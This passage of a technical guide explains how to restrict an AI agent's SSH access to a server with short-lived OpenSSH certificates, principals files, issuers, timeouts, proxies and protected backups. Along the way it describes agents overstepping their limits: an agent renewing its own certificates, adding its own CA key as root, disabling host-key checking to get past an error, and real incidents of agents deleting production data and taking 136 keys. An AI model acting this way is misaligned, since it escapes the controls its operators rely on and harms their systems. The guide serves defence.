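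| Serial number | A number that identifies the certificate, or zero | 1001 |
| Type | User or host | User |
| Key ID | Free text for the server's log | `release-1001` |
| Principals | Names that the server matches against accounts | `app1-release` |
| Valid after | Start time | The time of signing |
| Valid before | End time | Ten minutes later |
| Critical options | Restrictions | A forced command and a source address |
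| Extensions | Permissions | None |
| Reserved | Nothing at present | Empty |
| Signature key | The CA's public key | The public key of the developer's CA |
| Signature | The CA's signature over all the other fields | Calculated by `ssh-keygen` |

The CA signs a hash, a short digest of the certificate's contents. If attackers could predict those contents exactly, they might prepare a harmless request and a harmful certificate with the same hash, then move the signature from one to the other. According to OpenSSH, the random bytes in the nonce make this attack infeasible.

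The two times are numbers of seconds since the start of 1970, in UTC. A certificate is valid at time t if

valid after ≤ t < valid before.

A start of zero and the largest possible end mean that the certificate has no time limit.

The agent can't extend its own certificate, because changing any field invalidates the signature. It also can't use the certificate to sign others, because an SSH server accepts only a plain key as a CA. Web certificates, by contrast, can form chains in which one authority certifies the next.

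### Critical options and extensions

A server must enforce every critical option in a certificate, and must refuse the certificate if it doesn't recognise one. It ignores any extension that it doesn't recognise. OpenSSH generally uses critical options to restrict access and extensions to grant it, so an old server refuses a certificate that contains a new restriction instead of ignoring the restriction. If the server ignores a new permission, the user only lacks a feature.

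Miller's draft defines three critical options for user certificates. `force-command` sets the command the server runs, and `source-address` lists the addresses from which the certificate works. `verify-required` requires the user of a key held in a hardware device to pass a check such as a PIN or fingerprint.

Five of the six extensions permit features that many sessions don't need: a terminal, port forwarding, ssh-agent forwarding, X11 forwarding, and running the start-up script `~/.ssh/rc`. A certificate without the port-forwarding extension cannot be used to forward ports. The sixth extension lets a hardware key sign without a touch.

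A team can define its own critical options and extensions, with its domain in the name. To record a task number in the certificate, the team should use an extension, because ordinary OpenSSH servers refuse a certificate with an unknown critical option.

### Trusting the CA on app1

An administrator can make a server trust a CA in two places. A line in `authorized_keys` that begins with `cert-authority` makes one account trust it. The `TrustedUserCAKeys` setting in `sshd_config` names a file of trusted CA keys, which only an administrator can normally change. On app1, two lines go into the existing `Match User agent-*` block:

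```
    TrustedUserCAKeys /etc/ssh/agent_ca.pub
    AuthorizedPrincipalsFile /etc/ssh/principals/%u
```

Because `TrustedUserCAKeys` is inside this block, certificates signed by the CA work only for the three agent accounts. If the directive were by itself at the top of the file, someone with a certificate for the principal `root` could log in as root, unless the administrator had disabled root logins.

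The second line determines which principals open which account. Without it, according to OpenBSD's *sshd_config*, the account's name must appear among the principals. That is convenient but can be too broad, because a user certificate has no field for the servers where it is valid. If a staging server trusted the same CA and also had an account called `agent-deploy`, a certificate with that name would open both. Miller (2010), in *Certificates and authorized principals*, announced the alternative, in which each server keeps its own list of acceptable names. The lists on app1 use names that include the server:

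| File in `/etc/ssh/principals` | Line | What the principal permits |
|---|---|---|
| `agent-deploy` | `restrict app1-release` | The dispatcher's release requests |
| `agent-upload` | `restrict app1-release` | Uploading the signed package |
| `agent-read` | `restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/agent-dispatch" app1-logs` | Log checks through the dispatcher |
| `agent-read` | `restrict app1-diagnosis` | An ordinary shell for diagnosis |

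Each line can start with the same options as a line in `authorized_keys`. The last line replaces the temporary diagnosis keys. When a fault needs investigation, the developer issues a certificate for `app1-diagnosis`, and nobody has to edit a file on app1.

Root should own these files, as it does the lists of keys. The administrator also has to delete the agent's old keys from `/etc/ssh/authorized_keys`, because plain keys still work after certificates are turned on, and they have no expiry time.

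A `Match` block can turn the list off for some accounts with `AuthorizedPrincipalsFile none`. OpenSSH disclosed in October that servers before version 10.6 treated `none` in such a block as a file name. On an older server, the administrator should test a certificate login after using that setting.

### How app1 checks a login

The agent runs `ssh -i agent_key agent-deploy@app1 'release 2.4.1'`. The client finds the certificate in `agent_key-cert.pub` and sends it in place of the plain public key. app1 then makes these checks:

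1. **Trusted CA.** The CA's public key in the certificate must appear in `/etc/ssh/agent_ca.pub`. Anyone can create a CA and sign a certificate, so a valid signature alone proves little.
2. **Signature.** The CA's signature must match the contents, and the server must accept its algorithm.
3. **Revocation.** Neither the certificate nor its keys may be on the server's list of revoked keys, if it has one.
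4. **Type and options.** The certificate must be for a user, and the server must recognise every critical option.
5. **Time.** The server's clock must show a time within the certificate's limits.
6. **Principal.** At least one principal must appear in the list for `agent-deploy`. Here, `app1-release` does.
7. **Source address.** The connection must come from an address that the certificate permits.
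8. **Private key.** The client's signature must show that it can use the private key that belongs to the certificate.
9. **Session.** The server applies the restrictions, starts the dispatcher and passes it the text `release 2.4.1`.

SSH programs can run the checks in a different order, but Miller's draft requires them to verify the CA's signature before they make any decision based on the certificate. If any of the first eight checks fails, app1 rejects the certificate.

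According to OpenBSD, if a certificate and the options on the server differ, the server applies the "most restrictive union" of the two. A certificate that permits port forwarding therefore can't override `DisableForwarding yes` on app1.

### When several places set a command

Commands can't add up in this way, because the server can run only one of them. In this table, A, B and C are different commands:

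| Certificate | Options on the server | `ForceCommand` setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | A runs |
| None | B | None | B runs |
| A | A | None | A runs |
| A | B | Any | The server refuses the certificate |
| A | None | C | C runs |

The second column covers a `command="…"` option on a `cert-authority` line or in the principals file. FreeBSD includes OpenSSH's test of the option in the principals file. The test puts `command="true"` before the principal and has the client request `false`, a program that always fails. The login succeeds because the server runs `true` instead.

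On app1, `agent-deploy` and `agent-upload` each have a `ForceCommand`, which overrides any command in the certificate. One certificate can therefore give access to both accounts. The server starts the dispatcher for `agent-deploy` and the file-transfer program for `agent-upload`.

The precedence makes it harder to issue a certificate for one particular release. If the CA sets `force-command` to `release 2.4.1`, app1 still starts the dispatcher, and `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND` contains only the client's request, so the agent could ask for version 2.4.0 instead. In a reply on the openssh-unix-dev mailing list, Miller (2025) suggests the `ExposeAuthInfo` setting, which makes the certificate available to the session in a temporary file. A longer dispatcher could read the approved command from that file and refuse any other request.

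### Issuing a certificate for one release

The developer first creates a CA key with `ssh-keygen -t ed25519 -f agent_ca` on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and copies `agent_ca.pub` to app1. Whoever controls the private half can create a certificate for any principal that app1 accepts from this CA. Before each release, the developer signs the agent's public key:

```
ssh-keygen -s agent_ca -I release-1001 -z 1001 \
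  -n app1-release -V +10m \
  -O clear \
  -O force-command=/usr/local/bin/agent-dispatch \
  -O source-address=203.0.113.7/32 \
  agent_key.pub
```

OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen* explains each part:

- `-s agent_ca` signs with the CA's private key. The key can also stay in a hardware token, with `-D`, or in ssh-agent, with `-U`.
- `-I release-1001` sets the key ID.
- `-z 1001` sets the serial number. The default is zero for every certificate, so the number would not tell one from another.
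- `-n app1-release` sets the principal. Several names can follow, separated by commas.
- `-V +10m` makes the certificate valid from now until ten minutes from now. Without `-V`, it is valid from 1970 to the distant future.
- `-O clear` removes the default permissions.
- `-O force-command=…` sets the forced command.
- `-O source-address=203.0.113.7/32` permits exactly one address, which must be the one that app1 sees. In an office that shares one public address, everybody there meets this condition.
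- `agent_key.pub` is the public key to sign. The certificate goes into a new file, `agent_key-cert.pub`.

A relative time such as `+10m` is also safer than a date. Before version 10.6, `ssh-keygen` could mishandle daylight saving time when converting dates, making some expiry times wrong by up to an hour. A one-hour error could make a ten-minute certificate expire before its first use or last for more than an hour.

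By default, `ssh-keygen` adds all five permissions for terminals, forwarding and the start-up script, even if the command also contains `force-command`. The `clear` option removes them. Without it, app1's configuration would still refuse forwarding, but another server that accepted the same principal might allow forwarding, which bypasses a forced command. The developer could instead disable the unwanted permissions one by one, with options such as `no-port-forwarding`, but might forget one. After `clear`, the developer can add back any permission that the task needs, such as `-O permit-pty` for a terminal.

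`ssh-keygen -L -f agent_key-cert.pub` prints the finished certificate. For this release, it should list one principal, two critical options and no extensions.

A CA key may stay in use for years, and Miller's draft requires an algorithm that will remain secure for that long. An attacker who could forge the CA's signature, perhaps one day with a quantum computer, could log in to every server that trusts the CA. Since version 10.6p2, released in November, OpenSSH has allowed a CA to sign with a hybrid scheme that combines Ed25519 with a method designed to resist quantum computers, according to OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026). Servers need that version to accept such certificates by default. rueda (2026) reports in *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)* that the development version now creates 384-bit ECDSA keys by default, so a script that creates a CA key should specify the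 type with `-t`.

### Certificates without principals

If the developer forgets `-n`, the certificate has an empty list of principals. OpenSSH's original description of the format defines an empty list as valid for any principal, so the certificate could work for every account.

The server did not follow that definition consistently. Candler (2022), in *Certificate spec anomaly?*, pointed out that the manual ruled out certificates without principals for a CA trusted through `TrustedUserCAKeys`. The danger lay in CAs trusted through a `cert-authority` line in `authorized_keys`. *User certificates with empty principals?* describes tests on OpenSSH 8.2, in which a certificate with an empty list worked only if that line had no `principals=` option. The tester was worried because Vault, a program that issues credentials, could apparently produce a certificate without principals even when its settings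 limited users to certain names.

Miller (2025), in *anyone using certificates with an empty principals section?*, called the behaviour a "footgun" and proposed removing it. OpenSSH (2026) did so in version 10.3, released in April, so an empty principals list now never matches. User certificates don't support wildcards, so `-n '*'` doesn't restore the old behaviour.

Some people had relied on certificates without principals. In *cert-authority handling in authorized_keys broken*, one user reports that they had worked for years on personal machines, in some cases even for root, and then stopped. opkssh, which lets people log in to servers with an identity from a web login, also used them. Heilman (2026) writes in *anyone using certificates with an empty principals section?* that opkssh now puts a dummy name in the certificate, and the server accepts that name only after opkssh has checked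 the user's identity.

Version 10.3 also fixed an error in how the server compared names in a certificate with those in a `principals=` option. The server could wrongly accept a certificate, but only if a CA had issued it with a comma in a name. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35414* (2026) lists this fix in packages with older version numbers, but those packages may not include the changed rule for empty lists. Neither problem affects app1, because it trusts the CA through `TrustedUserCAKeys`. A signing script should still refuse to run without a principal, since other servers may trust the same CA differently.

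### Making sure that the server is app1

Host certificates let the agent recognise the server. On a first connection, `ssh` has no stored copy of the server's key, so it prompts the user to accept or reject the key. If a developer rebuilds an agent's container for each task, every connection may be a first one, and an unattended agent may have nobody to answer the prompt. Many developers therefore set `StrictHostKeyChecking no`, which accepts any unknown key.

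An attacker who can redirect the connection, for example by supplying a false network address for `app1`, can then pose as the server. The impostor can't use the agent's signature to log in to the real `app1`, but it receives the uploaded package and every request, and it can send back any text. The agent might read that the release succeeded when nothing has happened, or find planted instructions in what looks like the output of `status`.

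To prevent this, the developer creates a second CA for hosts and signs app1's public host key:

```
ssh-keygen -s host_ca -I app1-host -h -n app1 -V +52w \
  ssh_host_ed25519_key.pub
```

The `-h` option creates a host certificate, and `-n` now gives the name that clients use to reach the server. The administrator copies the result to app1 and points to it with the `HostCertificate` setting. The agent's container gets one line in `/etc/ssh/ssh_known_hosts`:

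`@cert-authority app1 ssh-ed25519 AAAA...`

This line makes `ssh` trust the host CA only for the name `app1`. When `ssh` connects, it checks the CA's signature, the certificate's time limits and whether `app1` is among its principals. If the administrator rebuilds app1 with a new host key and signs that key with the CA, the container needs no change. Because hosts have a separate CA, somebody who steals one CA key can't both log in as the agent and impersonate the server.

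The developer also has to set `StrictHostKeyChecking yes` in the container, because an impostor can offer a key without a certificate, and a client that accepts unknown keys would still connect. The agent can remove this protection by adding `-o StrictHostKeyChecking=no` to its own command, perhaps to get past an error.

Version 10.3 also changed host certificates. They can now list wildcards such as `*.example.com` as principals, but clients refuse host certificates that list no principals. Ghosh (2026), in *anyone using certificates with an empty principals section?*, describes servers whose names and addresses change, and found no certificate for them that both old and new clients would accept. A certificate that lists a fixed name such as `app1` works with both.

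### A certificate for root is still root

A certificate limits how and when somebody can log in, but it doesn't change any file permission or `sudo` rule on the server. After login, the session's processes have the same user ID and groups as they would with a plain key.

If the developer had kept the old `deploy` account and signed a ten-minute certificate for it without a forced command, the agent would have had root on app1 for ten minutes. That is long enough to do serious damage, since PocketOS lost its production volume in nine seconds. The agent could also have used root to add its own CA key to `/etc/ssh/agent_ca.pub`, then signed itself a new certificate at any time.

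## Issuing short-lived certificates and what expiry does

A developer can sign one certificate a week by hand, but not one for every log check an agent makes overnight. Teams that need more run an issuer, a program that controls the CA key and signs certificates on request. The issuer's settings determine who can get a certificate, which accounts it gives access to and how long it lasts.

### From request to expiry

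The University of Tartu's *Secure SSH access*, written for a course, describes how this works for a job on GitLab, a service that hosts code and runs tests and releases automatically. Suppose the developer moves the release agent from the laptop to such a job. A release then has these steps:

1. The agent's runtime, the software that starts the agent and runs its commands, creates a new key pair.
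2. GitLab gives the job an identity token, a signed statement of the project, branch and environment that the job belongs to.
3. The runtime sends the token and the new public key to the issuer.
4. The issuer checks GitLab's signature and compares the token with its policy.
5. If the policy permits the request, the issuer signs a certificate for the principal `app1-release`, with fixed options and a lifetime of ten minutes.
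6. The agent uploads the package and logs in to app1, which checks the certificate.
7. After ten minutes, app1 refuses new logins with that certificate. Nobody has to delete anything.

The university's example policy gives a job five minutes of access under one account, but only if it comes from the main branch of a particular project and deploys to production. A job from any other branch gets no access, even with a valid token. As with signed builds, this restricts an agent only if the agent can't merge its own changes into the main branch.

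The identity token is also worth stealing, and typically lasts between five minutes and an hour. If the issuer accepts a token more than once, a thief could repeatedly exchange an hour-long token for ten-minute certificates, getting the last one just before the token expires, and so have access for almost 70 minutes.

### Vault, step-ca and opkssh

In Vault, an administrator writes a role, which is a named set of rules for certificates. With the settings in HashiCorp's *SSH secrets engine (API)*, a role for releases on app1 could look like this, if the job runs on a machine in the developer's office:

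```json
{
  "key_type": "ca",
  "allow_user_certificates": true,
  "allowed_users": "app1-release",
  "default_user": "app1-release",
  "ttl": "10m",
  "max_ttl": "10m",
  "default_critical_options": {
    "force-command": "/usr/local/bin/agent-dispatch",
    "source-address": "203.0.113.7/32"
  },
  "allowed_critical_options": "none@example.com"
}
```

A role's `ttl` sets only the default certificate lifetime, while `max_ttl` sets the longest lifetime a client can request. The sample role in HashiCorp's *Signed SSH certificates* sets `ttl` to 30 minutes but omits `max_ttl`, so a client could request any lifetime up to the system-wide limit. The role also accepts any user name. An administrator who copies it should add a `max_ttl` and restrict the allowed user names.

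Vault adds the default critical options only if a request includes none, and a request can include any option unless the role restricts them. An agent could therefore request a certificate with a different source address and no forced command. The last line of the role prevents this by permitting only an option that doesn't exist. If the agent requests that option, Vault leaves out the defaults, but app1 rejects the certificate because it doesn't recognise the option. The administrator can also put `from="203.0.113.7"` in the principals file on app1, so that the address limit doesn't depend on Vault.

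step-ca, a CA from the company Smallstep, accepts several kinds of proof. According to Smallstep's *Configuring step-ca Provisioners*, a person can use a company's web login, and a program in Kubernetes can use its service account. A virtual machine's cloud identity isn't enough to log in as a user, because step-ca accepts it only for host certificates. For an agent on a laptop, the developer can create a short-lived token outside the container and pass it in. The token fixes the names that the certificate may contain, and the key that signed the token stays outside. The sample configuration in Smallstep's *Configuring step-ca* allows user certificates to last from five minutes to 24 hours, with a default of 16 hours, so the administrator has to lower both the default and the maximum.

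opkssh works without a separate CA. According to OpenPubkey's *opkssh* (2026), the client puts the signed token from a user's web login into a certificate, and the server applies its own expiry policy when it checks the token. The choices are 12, 24 or 48 hours, a week, or the token's own expiry, which is usually an hour or two. The default is 24 hours. This suits a person who logs in every morning better than an agent that needs to make one release. opkssh also reads a list of permitted identities from the account's home directory, so an agent that could write there could let somebody else in.

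### Proof by a person and proof by the platform

The GitLab job uses workload identity: the platform running a program confirms the program's identity, so the program needs no stored secret. Tailscale, which accepts such identities from machines that join a network, argues that with careful configuration nobody can use one outside the automated job it belongs to. But the platform proves only where a request came from, so the job still gets a valid token if a planted instruction has taken over the agent.

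SSH logins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) require a second factor, a confirmation through a service called Duo, which a person can give but an agent can't. The laboratory's *Agentic Coding Best Practices* recommends that the user log in by hand, answer the Duo prompt and only then start the agent. The agent's sessions then share the user's open connection through a feature called multiplexing. That connection closes after 30 minutes without use. For longer work, the guide suggests keeping an ordinary session open, which means one confirmation can cover a whole day of commands that the user never sees.

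Having the developer approve each certificate gives the issuer more information, because the developer can see which account and task it is for. With too many requests, though, the developer would approve them out of habit, as with ssh-agent's prompts. For app1, it makes sense to let the platform vouch for log checks, which are frequent and can't change the application, and to have the developer approve each release.

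Either kind of proof can expire in the middle of a task. MIT CSAIL warns that agents usually mistake this for a temporary fault and try again. After repeated failures, the laboratory's systems block the agent's network address for two minutes. Each later block lasts twice as long, so the tenth would last about 17 hours. Colleagues who share the address lose access too. The laboratory offers users instructions for their agents, under which an agent should stop after the first failure, not try another host or a password, and ask the user to log in again.

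### The arithmetic of a short lifetime

Suppose that somebody copies a certificate and its private key at a random moment in the certificate's lifetime T. On average, the copy stays usable for T/2, which is five minutes for a ten-minute certificate and about six months for one that lasts a year. The ratio between the two is

(365 × 24 × 60) ÷ 10 = 52,560.

A thief also needs time to use the copy. If the delay d is shorter than T, the probability that the copy still works is

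1 − d/T.

The intruder in Sysdig's case logged in 218 seconds after fetching an SSH key. After that delay, a ten-minute certificate copied at a random moment in its lifetime would still work with a probability of 64%, and a five-minute certificate with a probability of 27%. According to the University of Tartu, a stolen certificate has "likely already expired" by the time an attacker can use it. With this delay, that is true of a five-minute certificate copied at a random moment, but not of a newly issued one. Sysdig's intruder requested the key from a store, and a store that issued five-minute certificates on request would have supplied a new one, still valid for more than a minute after the login.

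Expiry also ends access that everybody has forgotten. With one release a week, the agent has a valid certificate only 0.1% of the time. A plain key works all week and keeps working after the project ends, until somebody removes it.

A ten-minute certificate lifetime does very little to limit an agent during its task, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A shorter lifetime wouldn't help much, because the agent has to log in to do its work and it can do the damage in a single login.

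### Which recorded thefts would have failed

Only one of the credentials below is an SSH key, but the same two limits can apply to the others.

| Credential | Would a ten-minute lifetime have stopped its use? | Would a source-address limit? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's hosting token, in a file unrelated to the task | Almost certainly, unless somebody had just created it | Probably not, because the agent was working for PocketOS |
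| Hugging Face's reusable network key | Yes for the copy, which the agent used an hour after reading the store | Yes for the sandboxes outside the company |
| Hugging Face's key for signing identity tokens | No, because the agent could sign new tokens | Only if the servers set the limit themselves |
| Cloud credential from the marimo server | Yes for the copy, which the intruder used about an hour later | Yes, if the intruder used it from elsewhere |
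| SSH key for the bastion | No, unless it had expired in storage | Yes, unless the list included the intruder's Cloudflare addresses |

In the second and fourth rows, an intruder who still had access to the same server or store could have gone back for a new credential. Short lifetimes would not have shut those intruders out, but would have made them return repeatedly, giving defenders more chances to notice them.

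An address limit protects better than a short lifetime against someone who copies a credential and quickly uses it from another place. But many automated jobs run on hosted machines whose addresses change or are shared with other customers, which makes an address limit either impractical or too broad. Teams should use both an address limit and a short lifetime where possible.

### An agent that can renew its own access

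A ten-minute lifetime restricts the agent itself only if something stops it from getting another certificate. Many setups deliberately automate renewal. *Feature request* (Lutomirski, 2023) describes a client configuration that runs a command to refresh the certificate when `ssh` starts. An agent that can trigger such a command can keep its access indefinitely. step-ca doesn't renew user certificates, but a client can get a new certificate for the same key, which has the same effect.

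The developer can limit renewal by allowing the agent to request only one certificate. In Vault, `vault token create -use-limit=1` creates a login token that works once, and the developer can restrict it to the role for releases. If the release needs more than one certificate, the agent has to go back to the developer. The team may accept automatic renewal for overnight log checks, because the account used for them can do very little.

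The Agyn platform creates a network identity when an agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops, by default after five idle minutes (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026, *Agyn*). This ends access that someone might otherwise forget to revoke, but an agent can keep its identity for as long as it stays busy.

Renewal gives an administrator one place to cut off the agent's access. *oidc-ssh-ca* (Ishimoto, 2026) documents an emergency stop for a small CA and settings for certificate lifetime, forced command and source address. Once an issuer stops signing, the agent can open new connections only until its last certificate expires.

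### Connections that outlast the certificate

app1 checks a certificate's time limits only at login. A connection that opens in the certificate's last second can stay open for days, and with multiplexing the agent can run new commands over it without logging in again. These settings in the `Match User agent-*` block reduce the problem:

```
    MaxSessions 1
    UnusedConnectionTimeout 10s
    ChannelTimeout session=5m
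```

According to OpenBSD, `MaxSessions 1` effectively disables multiplexing. But it limits only the number of sessions open at once, so a client can still run one command after another if the connection stays open. `UnusedConnectionTimeout` closes a connection that has had no open session or forwarding for ten seconds. `ChannelTimeout` closes a session after five minutes without traffic, so a release script that prints nothing for longer than that would lose its connection. Both timeouts are off by default. The similar-looking `ClientAliveInterval` disconnects only clients that have stopped responding.

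None of these settings stops an agent that keeps sending commands. A fixed limit has to come from outside the SSH server. When the developer issues a certificate for diagnosis, the administrator can run this command as root:

`systemd-run --on-active=30m loginctl terminate-user agent-read`

After 30 minutes, systemd ends all login sessions of `agent-read` and the processes in them. `ChannelTimeout` is also weaker because a shell may keep running after the server closes its session. A job the agent scheduled with `cron` would still run even after `terminate-user`, so the administrator should not let these accounts use `cron`.

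Teleport, which sells server access software, acknowledges that waiting for a certificate to expire is sometimes too slow, for example during an attack. Its proxy can cut live connections when an administrator locks a session or an identity.

### Clock errors, revocation and outages

The server compares a certificate's times with its own clock. Let T be the lifetime, b the time by which the issuer backdates the start, and e the amount by which the server's clock is ahead of the issuer's. A new certificate works at once only if

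−b ≤ e < T.

Vault backdates certificates by 30 seconds by default. If app1's clock is more than 30 seconds slow, app1 refuses a new ten-minute certificate at first and still accepts it after it should have expired. If the clock is ten minutes fast, every ten-minute certificate has already expired when it arrives. Okta's *SSH to ASA Server Fails with Error Certificate Invalid* describes cases where the client reports only a general authentication failure and the reason appears in the server's log. An agent that sees the general message may start retrying. Automatic clock synchronisation avoids the problem, and it matters much more when certificates are short-lived.

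To cancel a certificate early, an administrator can add its serial number or key to a revocation list and name that file in the `RevokedKeys` setting. Every server needs the new list. Linux Identity, which sells a faster way to distribute lists, points out that configuration management tools rarely finish a cycle in under 15 minutes, so a ten-minute certificate will usually have expired by then. Revocation lists are more useful for certificates that last a day or longer. However, if a server can't read the file, it refuses public-key logins for all users, including the administrator.

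Revoking a certificate doesn't close an open connection, and revoking only its serial number doesn't stop the agent from getting another. If the agent misbehaves, the administrator should first block its identity at the issuer, then end its sessions on app1, and finally revoke its key if the certificate hasn't expired.

If the issuer is down for more than ten minutes, the agent can't release anything, including a fix for whatever caused the outage. Netflix reduced this risk for its own CA, BLESS, which issued certificates for five minutes of access, according to QCon New York's *BLESS*. Lewis explained that BLESS relied only on Amazon's cloud services, so engineers could use it to start Netflix's other systems when none of those systems were running.

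Some teams keep an emergency credential instead. Teleport's *Configuring Break-Glass SSH Access for Disaster Recovery* describes a program that keeps ready a certificate that works even when Teleport is down. Logins with this certificate bypass Teleport's session recordings and audit logs, and anyone who can read it can log in to every server set up to accept it. The agent should have no access to the machine that stores it. If the issuer is down, the agent can wait or report the failure, and a person can decide whether the release is urgent enough to use the emergency login.

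### Protecting the CA key

Somebody who steals the CA key can give a certificate any lifetime and any source address, so the issuer's limits no longer apply.

For web certificates, operators usually keep a root key offline and use it to certify a second key, which does the daily signing. Smallstep's *Production considerations when running a certificate authority server* recommends keeping at least two copies of the root key in separate places, and storing the second key in a hardware security module or cloud key service, either of which can sign data without releasing the key. SSH certificates can't form such a chain, so app1 directly trusts the key that does the daily signing. That makes protected storage more important for an SSH issuer. BLESS used Amazon's key service to protect its key, and the Enterprise edition of Vault can use externally managed keys.

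An intruder who controls the issuer can still make it sign certificates, but can't take the key and use it later. With a hosted service such as the one described in Cloudflare's *Fearless SSH*, the provider runs the CA, so the customer must also trust the provider not to sign certificates for anybody else.

Replacing a CA key is easy when certificates last ten minutes. For a routine change, the administrator adds the new public key to `/etc/ssh/agent_ca.pub`, switches the issuer to the new private key, and deletes the old public key once the last old certificates have expired. After a theft, the administrator deletes the old public key immediately, and the only disruption is that the agent has to request a new certificate. Connections the thief has already opened continue until somebody ends them.

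The settings on app1 also limit a thief with the key to what the three agent accounts permit, which includes a shell as `agent-read` and signed releases as `agent-deploy`.

### Letting a proxy hold the credential

Tailscale describes two main ways to avoid leaving long-lived credentials where an intruder can read them. One is to use a service such as Vault that issues short-lived credentials, though Tailscale says such a service takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. The other is to use a credential-injecting proxy, like the one in Claude Code that puts the real token into outgoing requests.

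Claude Code's proxy can do this only for web requests, so SSH needs a different kind of proxy. The agent has to open its SSH connection to that proxy, which opens a second connection to app1 with its own key or certificate. The SSH proxy can read the commands that pass between the two connections, so it can record or refuse them, and it can end a session at a fixed time.

A simpler version for app1 is an MCP server in a separate container. The server holds the key and offers the agent one tool for each of the dispatcher's requests. Agyn similarly puts secrets into the container of the tool that needs them, which shares neither files nor processes with the agent's container. Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services, but their evaluation compares the features of five platforms and includes no attacks.

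Tailscale recently bought a company that makes such a proxy, and believes that a full deployment would have kept the intruding agent from getting the 136 keys at Hugging Face and logged each attempt to use one. The proxy would plausibly have stopped the agent from reading the keys, but the agent had already taken over a production server and could have sent requests through the proxy for as long as the proxy accepted that server's identity.

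Like ssh-agent, a proxy prevents the agent from copying credentials but not from misusing them. If the agent can call the proxy at any time, its access doesn't expire. The proxy also holds the credentials of every agent behind it, so it needs the same protection as a CA key.

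## What an agent can still do from a limited account

Of the agent's three accounts on app1, only `agent-read` can get a shell, and only with a certificate for diagnosis. None has general root access. An agent can still do serious damage from these accounts, some of it without breaking any rules.

### A bad release is a permitted release

The dispatcher accepts `release 2.5.0` if the build server signed that version, so the agent can still install a version with a bug that the reviewer missed. It can also install a version at the wrong time, for example before the developer has run the script that adds a database column the version needs.

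An agent that keeps retrying a failed release can also take the application down. By default, systemd won't start a service more than five times in ten seconds, so rapid restarts can leave the application stopped. `install-webapp` should reject a second release within about ten minutes of the last one, whose time it should keep in a file that only `installer` can write. `agent-upload` can also fill the disk, which stops the application from writing its log. If `/srv/upload` is on its own small file system, only uploads fail when it fills up.

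A staged release limits how many visitors encounter a bad version. The administrator runs a second copy of the application on another port, and the program that passes on visitors' requests sends 5% of them to the new version. If that version fails on a share p of requests, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that affects 1% of requests to the new version has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 of them. If the new version receives 5% of requests, the site has to receive about 6,000 in total, which may take minutes on a busy site and a day or more on a small one. The agent should be able to start the trial but not end it. The developer or a root-owned script that compares error rates can then move everyone to the new version.

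The trial protects visitors better than data because both copies use the same database. A version that wrongly deletes customer records can delete all of them while serving only one visitor in twenty.

Automatic rollback shortens any failure that gets past the trial. Every minute, a systemd timer can run a root-owned script that requests a page from the application. After three failures in a row, the script runs `rollback-webapp` as `installer` and restarts the service. It should do this only once per release, and only soon after the release. Otherwise, a database outage would roll the application back to older and older versions. Like any job that root runs, the script must not execute files from `releases`.

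A malicious version can pass this check by serving the page correctly. A rollback changes only the code, so if the bad version deleted rows or wrote the database password to a log, someone still has to restore the rows and replace the password.

### Backups that the application cannot delete

At PocketOS, a single request deleted the data and the backups. On app1, neither the agent's accounts nor `appsvc` should be able to delete a backup. This limit includes `appsvc` because the agent installs the code that runs under it.

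The simplest arrangement is for a separate server to fetch the backups, so that app1 holds no credential for the place that stores them. The backup server logs in to app1 as a new account, `db-backup`, whose key has a forced command:

`restrict,command="pg_dump --format=custom webapp",from="203.0.113.20" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... nightly-backup`

`pg_dump` reads the `webapp` database and sends a copy back over the SSH connection. The account needs a database role that can read every table but change none, such as `pg_read_all_data`, which PostgreSQL has included since version 14. A second key allows `tar` to run as `appsvc`, through a `sudo` rule with fixed arguments, to copy visitors' uploads. With this setup, somebody who becomes root on app1 can spoil future backups but can't delete the old ones.

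If app1 has to send its backups to cloud storage instead, its credential should allow it only to create new files. Permission to overwrite a backup is as dangerous as permission to delete it, unless the storage service keeps earlier versions that the credential can't remove.

With nightly backups, the team can lose up to a day of data, or more if it notices the damage late. If the backup server keeps 14 nightly copies and a faulty release corrupts records for 15 days before anybody notices, every copy contains some of the damage, so the team should keep a few monthly copies as well. It also needs to practise restoring them, since a backup that nobody has ever restored may be incomplete.

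### Secrets that any account can read

The mode of `settings.conf` keeps the agent from reading the database password there, but servers accumulate other copies of passwords. From the diagnosis shell, `agent-read` can look in all of these places:

| Where the secret is | Why `agent-read` can see it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten copy such as `/srv/webapp/settings.conf.bak` | Programs often create files that every account can read | Delete the copy and replace the password |
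| An `Environment=` line in `webapp.service` | `systemctl show` prints it for any account | Move the password to `settings.conf` |
| The arguments of a running program | `ps` normally lists every account's processes | Have the program read the password from a file |
| An engineer's home directory | Older installations let every account enter it | Set its mode to 0700 |
| The application's log | Reading the log is the account's purpose | Stop the application from logging secrets |

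Making `webapp.service` unreadable wouldn't solve the problem in the second row, because systemd itself discloses the values. No permission can solve the problem in the last row. Alderson also names log files as a place where agents find secrets. A web application that logs the full address of each request may log password-reset links, and anyone who reads one in time can take over a visitor's account.

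The administrator can search app1 with the agent's own permissions:

```
sudo -u agent-read find / -xdev -type f -readable \
  -exec grep -lIE 'PRIVATE KEY|password|secret|token' {} + 2>/dev/null
```

This command prints the name of every text file that `agent-read` can open and that contains one of these words. Most of the results will be documentation. The command searches only one file system and misses secrets in files that contain none of these words, so a short list doesn't prove that the server has no exposed secrets.

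### Connections from app1 to other systems

From a shell on app1, the agent can connect to other systems on the server's network. Some internal services accept connections from any machine on that network without a password.

On a cloud server, the agent may also be able to get cloud credentials without finding them in a file. As packetmischief.ca's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) explains, Amazon's servers have a metadata service at 169.254.169.254. If the team has assigned a cloud role to the server, the service supplies temporary credentials for that role. Any account on the server can normally request them, including the agent's limited one.

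AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* describes a setting that makes the service require a session token. An agent with a shell can still use the service, because any program on the server can request a token. The best protection is to assign no role to a server that doesn't need one. If app1 needs a role, the administrator can restrict which accounts may contact the service.

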